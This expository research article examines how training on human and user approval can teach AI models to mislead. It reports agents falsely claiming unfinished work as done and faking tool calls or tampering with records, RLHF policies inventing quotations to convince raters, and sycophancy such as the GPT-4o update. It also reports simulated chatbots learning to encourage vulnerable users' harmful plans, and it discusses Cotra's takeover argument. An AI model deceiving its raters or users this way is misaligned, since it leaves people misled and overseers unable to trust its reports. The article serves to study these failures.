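Nobody has yet shown that approval training causes these false reports in released agents. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether it does, and Yang and colleagues also treat it as an open hypothesis. The explanation is plausible because claiming to have read 240 proofs takes far less work than reading them, and a grader who sees only the report may reward both equally. A report that admits a gap might score lower than one that claims to be complete.

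The most direct evidence about a released model comes from OpenAI, which, according to Smyth and colleagues, blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Experiments on other systems show that this can happen. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model trained to predict the output of software tools learned to add assurances of success. These raised its scores from an AI judge without making its predictions more accurate. In another experiment, a simulated booking assistant trained on user ratings learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through.

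False reports could also arise when graders make no mistakes. If the training tasks were easy enough that a model always did the work it reported, the reward would never have distinguished doing the work from only claiming to have done it. The model might then report its work accurately throughout training and overclaim only on longer or more tedious tasks. Better graders wouldn't fix this unless developers also added tasks that models tend to leave unfinished.

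OpenAI tried something similar after o3 by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. This may explain GPT-5's openness about its synthetic files. But the three later GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. A model trained to admit that a task is impossible may not learn to admit that it left a possible one unfinished, although other changes between the models could also explain the difference.

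A more direct remedy is to check reports against the agent's records. Yang and colleagues built a detector that does this using GPT-6 Astra. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. They warn that training against an imperfect detector could teach agents to evade it. Records are also useful only if the agent can't forge them. Smyth and colleagues note that METR, an evaluation organisation, examined roughly 1,300 transcripts from the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Some agents expected the scorer to inspect their records and tested ways of tampering with them, and at least 96 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

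## When wrong answers convince the rater

A rater who has the whole answer and everything needed to check it can still approve a mistake if finding it would take more time or skill than the rater has. Showing this rater more of the model's work doesn't help much. In the best-known experiment on this problem, Wen and colleagues reported that RLHF made models better at convincing people but not better at the task. Other researchers later found serious faults in how those models had been trained.

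### Asking people to find the mistakes

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the most popular wrong one. The policy had to pick an option and argue for it. The programming problems came from the APPS benchmark.

The policies were small, with 7 billion parameters each. After an imitation stage, the researchers trained them with PPO on three reward signals. One reading policy's reward came from a general preference model, fitted to 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. Another's came from a task-specific model, fitted to people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions. The programming policy was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

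Human raters then judged the policies' answers from before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programming answers. They had ten minutes per question and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and the researchers had dismissed candidates who did badly in a trial round, including some who accepted any argument in the model's answers.

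| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preference model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific preference model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three settings. In the second row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

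Approval and error rates together reveal which answers gained approval. Approving more wrong answers raises both rates, while approving more right answers raises approval and lowers the error rate. If correctness stays exactly the same, then, as shares of all answers,

extra wrong answers approved = (rise in approval + rise in error rate) / 2

extra right answers approved = (rise in approval − rise in error rate) / 2

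For programming, this gives 14.35 points for wrong programs and −0.05 for right ones, so practically all of the rise in approval came from wrong programs. For reading with the general preference model, the figures are 8.4 and 1.0. With the task-specific model, they are 10.8 and −4.8, so evaluators also became less willing to accept correct answers.

The false-positive rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, about 100 in each setting. The sample is small, but the increases are large, and the error rate rose for most evaluators (71% with the task-specific model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming). Carelessness doesn't explain the result, since the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

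### How the answers misled people

Both the starting policy and the trained one invented evidence for wrong answers, but the trained policy's was more convincing. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds towards open-access journals. The trained policy chose the wrong option and backed it with made-up quotations full of figures, such as a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. An evaluator agreed, citing the statistics. The trained policy also quoted real fragments of a passage selectively, which can fool even a reader who looks them up.

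The trained policy's arguments were also more consistent. In one case, the starting policy argued for one option, then drifted into arguing for the other, and the evaluator noticed. The trained policy argued for the same option throughout, and any faults in its logic were harder to see.

In programming, the trained policy's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, even though the policy had no access to them. The starting policy's wrong programs typically failed the first test. In one pair, the program that fooled the evaluator passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the one the evaluator caught passed 58.3%. The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the student evaluators relied on testing. These programs also contained fewer of the obvious errors that the students looked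 for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

A control run suggests that rewarding approval caused much of the rise in false positives. When Wen and colleagues trained the policies on true correctness instead, correctness improved and the false-positive rate rose much less. On the reading task, the policy's explanations became unconvincing, since the reward didn't depend on them, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure.

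The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the policy's internal activity. Their method did little better than guessing, though a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Perhaps the RLHF policy had no internal sign of deceit because it had only learned to write programs that pass easy tests.

### Faults in the experiment

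*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* mainly claimed that models learn to mislead people under "a standard RLHF pipeline". Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs made the pipeline unrealistic and may have produced much of the effect. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback can reward models for misleading people.

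They found two faults in the reading task. First, during reinforcement learning, the code cut every story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o, given the full and shortened versions, classified 88.6% of the shortened training stories as no longer containing enough information to settle the question, so the policy usually had to guess. Second, the preference model received the question, the options and the policy's argument, but not the story. It could reward an argument for sounding right, but couldn't check its quotations or correct the policy's guesses.

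When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the general preference model, the score rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original paper. But their policies answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. Even the imitation-stage policy that Wen and colleagues had released chose B for 88.5% of questions. The policy had evidently not learned to answer questions about stories, either before or during RLHF.

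The critics then gave the full story to both the policy and the preference model, which required a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, that could read longer texts. They also made the policy reason before answering, and rewrote the preference model's instructions so that it would distrust any quotation that didn't match the story word for word. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the score.

The critics then removed the story again but kept their other changes, to find out how much the missing text mattered. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, unlike in the previous run, which shows that access to the story matters a great deal. However, accuracy no longer fell as the score rose, so the missing text alone doesn't explain the original decline. The change of model or instructions must have contributed, but the critics did not test these separately.

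Chandna and colleagues count this last run as free of *reward hacking*, which they define as a rising score with falling accuracy. Wen and colleagues' claim doesn't require accuracy to fall. If approval rises while correctness stays flat, the policy has become more convincing without becoming more accurate. A run in which the model gains score while guessing could fit that description.

The successful rerun shows that *q*, the share of correct answers, can rise a long way when the policy and the preference model both have access to the story. It doesn't show that the wrong answers had become less convincing. About 28% of the answers were still wrong, and the critics did not ask people to judge them, so the rerun doesn't measure *f*, the false-positive rate. The task-specific preference model had no access to the stories either, but the critics did not test it, mainly because they lacked computing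 power.

### What survives

Wen and colleagues replied in a section of the critique, at the invitation of Chandna and colleagues. They said they had designed the reward to be flawed in order to simulate imperfect supervision, since a real rater with limited time can't check every answer against a long article. They also said they had never instructed the policies to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception. On the shortened stories, they pointed out that popular training software often cuts off long inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it.

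Hiding the story from the preference model is partly defensible, because many raters do judge answers without reading the source. But those raters are uninformed, like a rater who sees only an agent's final message, and the experiment was meant to study people who have the material and still miss the error. Hiding the story from the policy is harder to justify, because a developer who noticed that a model was answering questions about text it had not been given would fix the problem before training. The paper mentioned neither limitation, so readers had no reason to doubt that the setup was standard.

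The human evaluators' judgements still stand, because they had the full passages. They approved about two-thirds of the trained policies' wrong answers. But a passage of 5,000 tokens is well over 3,000 words, too much to read carefully in three minutes. The reading experiment therefore shows that when a policy can't earn reward by being right, training can make it more convincing, and that people short of time will be convinced. It doesn't measure how often this happens in a well-run RLHF project.

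The evidence from the programming task is stronger. Length limits affected this task too, cutting off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and restricting programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that students found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues nevertheless write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The control run supports their view, since it presumably had the same limits and training on true correctness raised the false-positive rate much less. It is uncertain how far the finding extends, because there were only ten evaluators, the increase in their error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the reward was a simple rule instead of a model fitted to human choices. The rule checked two easy tests, which gave the policy an incentive to write programs that pass easy tests.

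### Indifference to the truth

The reading policy usually lacked the information needed to answer correctly. Models can also learn to make false claims when they have the relevant facts. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with shopping assistants based on small Llama models. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for whether it is true.

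A customer asks which of three products has some feature, such as an OLED screen. The assistant sees a table of product details, while the customer sees only the prices. The researchers varied what the table said about the cheapest product, and a language model classified the assistant's claims about it. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| What the table said about the feature | Assistant claimed it was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
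|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the assistant said yes most of the time whatever the table showed. An older model, Llama-2-7B, changed in much the same way.

To separate indifference from ignorance, the researchers compared each claim with the model's *internal belief*, the probability it gave to the statement when asked a multiple-choice question. They then calculated

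Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

If claims follow beliefs with a correlation of 0.8, the index is 0.2. A consistent liar with a correlation of −0.8 also gets 0.2, because the lies still depend on what the liar believes. The index approaches 1 only when claims are unrelated to beliefs. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The models' beliefs deteriorated less than their claims did, so the researchers conclude that the models mostly still understood the products but had stopped reporting what they knew. A multiple-choice probability is a crude measure of belief, but the table alone makes indifference plausible, since the model had the correct information in its prompt.

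The assistants came from an earlier project, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained them using a larger Llama model in the role of the customer, not human raters. The simulated customer chose between pairs of conversations, and judged the service before finding out whether the product was suitable. Its satisfaction rose during training, while the real value of its decisions fell below zero, the value of buying nothing. When the simulated customer saw a likely outcome before judging, satisfaction and value both rose. The experiment is therefore closer to a case of hidden information than to one in which a rater examines the evidence and misses the mistake.

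The shopping result is also a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere. Liang and colleagues looked for four kinds of misleading language, including vague qualifiers and unsupported claims. These became 27 to 58 percentage points more common in the shopping task, but the increase was 8 to 10 points across 100 other assistant roles and 4 to 10 on political prompts. The labels are doubtful too, because OpenAI's o3-mini assigned them and people given the same task barely agreed with one another. However, o3-mini matched the human verdict whenever at least 80% of people agreed.

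Of the four kinds, *paltering* is particularly hard for a rater to catch. It means misleading someone with true statements, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. A rater who checks each sentence of such an answer will find nothing wrong, because the fault is in what the answer leaves out. Before RLHF, paltering and unsupported claims each lowered the value of the customer's decision by roughly half a point on a scale from −1 to 1. After RLHF, paltering lowered it by 0.89 points, more than any other kind did.

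### How persuasive current models are

The policies in these experiments were small models from 2023 and 2024. Much more capable ones might mislead raters more effectively. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people, who exchanged typed messages with a human or an AI system trying to persuade them.

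The first experiment used British policy questions, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with transcripts and examples of what the AI would have said did not close the gap.

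The gap did close when the researchers held the AI to human speed and length. Debaters wrote replies of about 54 words in a minute and a half, while the unrestricted AI wrote nearly 300 words almost at once. Under the limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely tracked how far opinions moved.

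Those claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion whether or not they were accurate. People's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of claims that were inaccurate. This resembles the case of the evaluators who accepted invented statistics about open-access journals, and it suggests that a rater may reward the amount of evidence without noticing its quality.

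The effect extended to money. When people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers.

Even so, changing someone's attitude is different from getting a wrong answer past a quality check. Most policy questions have no correct answer. The participants weren't looking for mistakes or paid to find them, whereas Wen and colleagues paid people to reach the right verdict and let the programmers run the code. The researchers in the persuasion experiments had also told the AI systems to persuade, so their results show that the systems can do it, but not that training on approval leads a model to use that ability against its raters.

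The persuasion mostly wore off. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring for politics but less so for training, because developers usually record a rater's verdict within minutes, and the preference model is trained on it even if the rater would change their mind the next day.

### When models outgrow their raters

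As models improve, they take on tasks that fewer people can judge. Ajeya Cotra's essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) makes a well-known argument about where this leads. Raters make systematic mistakes, and a sufficiently capable model can predict them. A policy that is honest even when the rater is wrong then earns less reward than one that says whatever the rater will approve, so training favours the second policy. Cotra's conclusion concerns AI takeover, but the argument also implies that the gap between approval and quality should widen as models improve.

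Whether it does depends partly on where the easiest gains in approval are. For small changes, and with *t*, the approval rate for correct answers, held fixed,

change in approval ≈ (t − f) × change in q + (1 − q) × change in f

The table compares raising correctness by ten percentage points with raising the false-positive rate by the same amount, assuming raters approve 90% of correct answers.

| Invented example | q (correct) | f (wrong answers approved) | Approval gained from 10 points more correctness | Approval gained from 10 points more false positives |
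|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the model | 0.9 | 0.4 | 5 points | 1 point |
| Difficult for the model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5 points | 5 points |
| Difficult for the model and the rater | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2 points | 8 points |

A model that is nearly always right has few wrong answers to make convincing, so if the tasks stayed the same, it would gain less from misleading raters as it improved. But developers have reason to keep adding harder tasks, since a model learns little from tasks it can already do. The gap between approval and quality should widen if the difficulty of checking the tasks grows faster than the model's ability to do them.

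In the table, both kinds of improvement are assumed to be equally easy to learn. One reply to the argument is that being right will usually remain the easier way to earn approval. The rerun of the reading experiment supports this, because the policy's accuracy rose by 23 points once it could read the story. An honest policy also works with every rater, while a deceptive one depends on making mistakes that each particular rater will miss, and may lose reward when a rater catches them.

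Honesty isn't always the simpler habit, though. The shopping assistants learned to say yes almost regardless of the facts, which is simpler than consulting the table. Misleading people also doesn't require a model of each rater's psychology. The programming policy used trial and error to find programs that passed the students' tests, without having seen any of the students. The reply therefore holds best where the policy can find the truth and the score depends on it. Once a model is more capable than its raters, it will often be better at finding the truth than before, but developers will find it harder to guarantee that the score depends on the truth.

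Another reply is that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take a lot of computation, but anyone with a computer can check them by multiplying them together. If most tasks were like this, raters could supervise models far more capable than themselves.

Programming is only partly like this. A failed test proves that a program is wrong, but a program can pass a handful of tests and still be wrong. The students in the experiment were capable programmers, yet they approved nearly half of the trained policy's wrong programs. The benchmark's full set of tests would have exposed most of those in seconds. Other tasks are even harder to check. A rater has to read the original to confirm that a summary omits nothing important, and career advice may take years to prove right or wrong.

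This reply also requires checking to be easier than producing something that only looks correct. A rater may need an hour to find the flaw in an argument that a model wrote in a few seconds. More time, better tests, or critique and debate between AI models can help raters keep up, so whether they fall behind, as Cotra assumes, depends partly on the resources developers choose to devote to checking.

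The evidence so far doesn't settle how the balance changes as models become more capable. Wen and colleagues studied only one size of model, and Chandna and colleagues changed the model, the instructions and the available text all at once in their rerun. A direct test would train increasingly capable policies on the same tasks with the same reward, have the same kind of raters judge each one under the same time limit, and record whether the false-positive rate rises.

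## Training on the ratings of users

Developers can also train on ratings from their users, most simply through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath a chatbot's reply. Users know things about their own requests that paid raters have to guess, but they have more reason to like a wrong answer.

### How users differ from paid raters

HelpSteer3's raters judged responses to other people's requests, and had to follow guidelines and justify their scores. A user judges one reply to their own question, by any standard they like, and often right after reading it. The user also has a stake in the answer. For example, someone who asks whether to confront a colleague may already want to hear yes. Shapira and colleagues expect more sycophancy when people judge replies to their own prompts, as users do.

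A user's rating can still be better informed than a stranger's. The user knows what the request meant, and may find out within a minute whether a suggested command works. It takes much longer to find out whether advice about money or health was right, and most users will have rated the reply before then.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why developers want to train on user ratings. The ratings are free and keep arriving, so a developer could keep training without paying for labels. They also come from real use and can help a model adapt to individual users, and satisfied users are good for business.

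A policy trained on users' ratings can also learn to please different people in different ways, because it has each user's words and perhaps notes from earlier conversations. Paid rating mostly avoids this risk. The policy usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its response, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also need a different training method, because each applies to a single response and the Bradley-Terry loss compares two responses to the same prompt. *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* (KTO) works with such unpaired labels by making approved responses more probable and disapproved ones less so.

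### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April, and in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

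According to the second post, OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

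A small calculation shows how changes that pass their tests separately can fail in combination. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.3 points below a plain one, while a new signal scores it 0.5 points above. If signals of the new kind make up a share *w* of the total reward, then

flattering reply's lead = 0.5w − 0.3(1 − w) = 0.8w − 0.3

The table assumes that 20% of the starting policy's replies are flattering and that β, the optimisation pressure, is 2.

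| Invented example | w | Flattering reply's lead | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0 | −0.3 | 12% |
| One new signal | 0.25 | −0.1 | 17% |
| Two new signals | 0.5 | +0.1 | 23% |

With either new signal alone, training still makes flattery rarer than it was at the start. With both, it makes flattery more common.

### Why OpenAI released it

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The small number of users who were given the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, even though OpenAI staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

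OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and its testers' vague unease. It went with the results, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests were a poor check on this update because they used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, and the training had also rewarded thumbs-up ratings. If users rate agreement too highly, both the training reward and the tests will favour an agreeable model.

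By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, to limit the damage, it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then announced changes to its process. It would treat problems such as deception, hallucination and an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the A/B tests looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and describe known limitations when announcing updates, even small ones. In its first post, OpenAI had also promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. That should help with advice that users later regret, but not with mistakes they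 never discover.

### What outsiders could check

Anyone who used ChatGPT that weekend could see how the model behaved, but the only evidence for why it behaved that way is OpenAI's own account. Neither post gives the weights of the reward signals, results from the A/B tests, or a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs signal. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

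The posts also differ slightly on the role of thumbs data. The first says OpenAI already used it to shape its models, and attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second calls it an additional reward signal introduced with this update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings less directly, but the posts don't say so. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using the ratings in this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years.

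OpenAI's account is plausible, since the company admits a serious misjudgement and the account fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that people rate affirming replies more highly. It supports the claim that user ratings contributed to the problem, but several things changed at once, so we can't tell from it how much the ratings contributed.

Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the tests overrule the experts' impressions, though this is easier to see in hindsight. The newsletter Interconnects points out that new models often behave oddly in ways that are hard to pin down, and that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky too. A company that stopped a launch whenever a tester felt uneasy might release very little.

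### Training on simulated users

Months before the GPT-4o update, Williams and colleagues isolated the effect of user ratings by making them the only reward in training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained Llama on these with KTO, and collected new conversations with the updated model.

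| Setting | What the simulated user wants | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit or plan, such as gambling or theft | To encourage it |
| Booking | A flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
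| Politics | A view on a divisive issue | To agree strongly, however extreme the user's position |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was considering selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing. Before training on ratings, the model had been almost entirely safe outside the advice setting, so this training had overridden much of its earlier safety training. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern, and an earlier version of the experiment with a different training method gave similar results.

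### Why a small minority can be enough

Most people seeking help with an addiction would not reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. A profile attached to each conversation described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and only these users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

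The formula for the ideal RLHF policy suggests why, because it depends on each response's score for the particular prompt and not on how many other users send similar prompts. If a prompt shows that a user is easily led, harmful encouragement earns a higher rating from that user, even if such users are rare. However, a policy may take longer to learn from rare examples.

If the prompt contains only a hint, the numbers matter. Suppose an easily led user rates a harmful reply 3 points above a good one, and anyone else rates it 5 points below. When the probability that a user is easily led is *s*, the harmful reply gains on average

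3s − 5(1 − s) = 8s − 5

points, which is positive only if *s* is above 62.5%. With no information beyond the 2% average, a policy would do better to behave well. But suppose that 90% of easily led users write something revealing, such as that they always do what the chatbot suggests, and only 1% of other users do. Among the users who write this, the share who are easily led is

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 65%

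and the harmful reply now pays.

The profiles in the main experiment made it easy to tell which users were easily led, so Williams and colleagues also tried subtler clues, with equal numbers of both kinds of user. When the profiles differed only in a preference for red or blue, the policy learned to target the easily led users even faster. When the opening messages were identical and only the later conversation could reveal the difference, the policy still learned to do harm but targeted it less accurately. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with easily led users and 20% of those with other users.

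### Safeguards that moved the problem

The researchers tried to prevent this by mixing standard safety data into the training, but the harmful behaviour decreased only a little, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. The safety data did improve the policy's results on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests might think the problem had gone away. But the tests had barely detected the harm even before the safety data was added. The policy trained with 2% easily led users scored no differently from the starting model, probably because the test prompts didn't contain the clues that triggered the behaviour.

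Filtering worked better, but not reliably. GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it considered harmful before the policy trained on them. This often reduced the harm, and in the booking setting it stopped the policy from claiming that failed bookings had gone through. But the policy learned instead to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had access to the failed tool calls, and its instructions explained that hiding errors was deceptive, but it still missed many of these subtler replies.

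In the therapy and politics settings, the filter recognised harmful replies much better, and the conversations that passed were far less harmful than average. But a policy trained only on these borderline conversations still became harmful. A filter removes the worst examples but doesn't change which of the remaining replies users rate most highly, so training can still make the policy more harmful.

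Reading the policy's reasoning might not reveal the problem either. When the researchers asked a trained policy to think in a private scratchpad, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This evidence is qualitative, and the researchers needed an unusually insistent prompt to get detailed reasons.

### What simulated users can show

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the setup are unrealistic. The booking tool always fails, and in the advice setting, users who take the harmful action have a good experience and then give higher ratings. The researchers argue that it is enough for a small share of real users to give such ratings, because the policy can learn to find them. This is a good reply to the objection that most people are more sensible than the simulated users, but they tested the smallest minorities only in the therapy setting.

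The same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was also both the policy and the simulated user in three of the four settings. A policy could learn to exploit quirks of the simulator that real people might not share, just as it can exploit flaws in a preference model. User ratings were the main reward, and the basic experiment had no separate signal for correctness or safety, whereas OpenAI used thumbs data as one signal among several. The experiment therefore shows what optimising hard for exploitable ratings can do, but it is a poor guide to how often a commercial chatbot would behave this way.

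Later studies support parts of the argument. Cheng and colleagues measured a taste for flattery in real people, but nobody trained a model on those people's ratings. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistants learned to mislead when trained on customer satisfaction, but a language model again simulated the customer. The GPT-4o update involved real users and real training, but it was not a controlled experiment. It makes the milder outcome, more flattery for everybody, much more plausible, but provides no evidence that the model singled out vulnerable users.

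Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to optimise for user feedback. This fits their result, but a handful of cases isn't enough to separate the effect of the training from the effect of who chooses companion chatbots.

### Voting leaderboards

Users' votes can also influence a model without being used to train it. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, supplied the comparisons for one of Wen and colleagues' preference models. Since 2023, visitors to the website have voted between the answers of two anonymous models, and the site has ranked the models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. Like the users of a chatbot, voters write their own prompts and follow no rater guidelines. A high rank brings publicity, so developers have a reason to optimise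 for voters' approval.

Developers can test several versions of a model privately and release the one that voters like best, which is best-of-N selection applied to whole models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data covering about 2 million votes and 243 models. It found that Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to the release of Llama 4 in April 2025, and that Google tested 10 between January and March that year.

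Private testing can raise a score through luck alone. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly ±20 points. If those are 95% margins, the random error has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. Arena is therefore right that the gap is ordinary noise. But a developer who can choose the higher-scoring of two identical copies gains 6 points on average, and one who can choose the highest-scoring of 27 gains about 22.

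This advantage fades as new votes come in, because the luck behind it doesn't repeat. Arena estimates that it is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks towards zero. Arena also rejects a simulation by Singh and colleagues that produced much larger gains, on the grounds that they chose how much the versions varied. The objection is fair. Their paper is also inconsistent about the simulated gain, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

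The part of the gain that comes from real differences between versions doesn't fade with fresh votes. Arena considers this part a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. However, the votes identify the version that people like best. If some versions differ mainly in how agreeable or well formatted their answers are, choosing between them by votes rewards those traits, and fresh votes won't correct this.

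Developers can also train on the prompts and votes they collect from Arena. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. Its win rates against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, respectively. Its scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The researchers read this as a sign of overfitting to the leaderboard. Arena objects that little can be inferred about human votes, because an AI grader judged the ArenaHard answers. The flat MMLU score is also weak evidence of overfitting, because practice in answering chat prompts could make a model more useful without teaching it new facts.

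Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. They also disagree about whether private testing favoured large companies. Arena says that any developer could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response skipped over the selective publication of scores. Arena has since said that if a developer tests more than ten versions in parallel, Arena will mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes have come in.

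### Llama 4

One version of Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard in April 2025. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this was an "experimental chat version" and not the model Meta released to the public. LMArena, as the site was then called, published more than 2,000 of the version's contests, in which it gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emojis. LMArena said Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. The standard version later ranked 32nd.

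Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained on test sets and attributed uneven results elsewhere to early technical problems. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said in an interview summarised by The Decoder that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

The fall from 2nd to 32nd shows that a developer can offer voters one model and the public another. In that case, even an accurate ranking is a poor guide to the model people will use. The fall doesn't measure how much emojis and formatting affect votes, because the two versions may have differed in other ways, and the scores of neighbouring models were often very close.

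### Correcting votes for style

The leaderboard's organisers already had a partial remedy. In 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group that started the site, introduced *style control*, which adds features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(a − b + c × difference in style)

*a* and *b* are the strengths of the two models, and *c* is how much voters reward the style. The regression estimates all three from the votes. The full version has separate terms for length, headers, bold text and lists.

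Suppose model A wins 57.4% of its contests with B, which corresponds to a lead of 0.3 points, and its answers are always one unit longer. If other contests show that each extra unit of length adds 0.2 points, A's lead without the length advantage is 0.1 points, and it would win only 52.5% of contests between answers of equal length.

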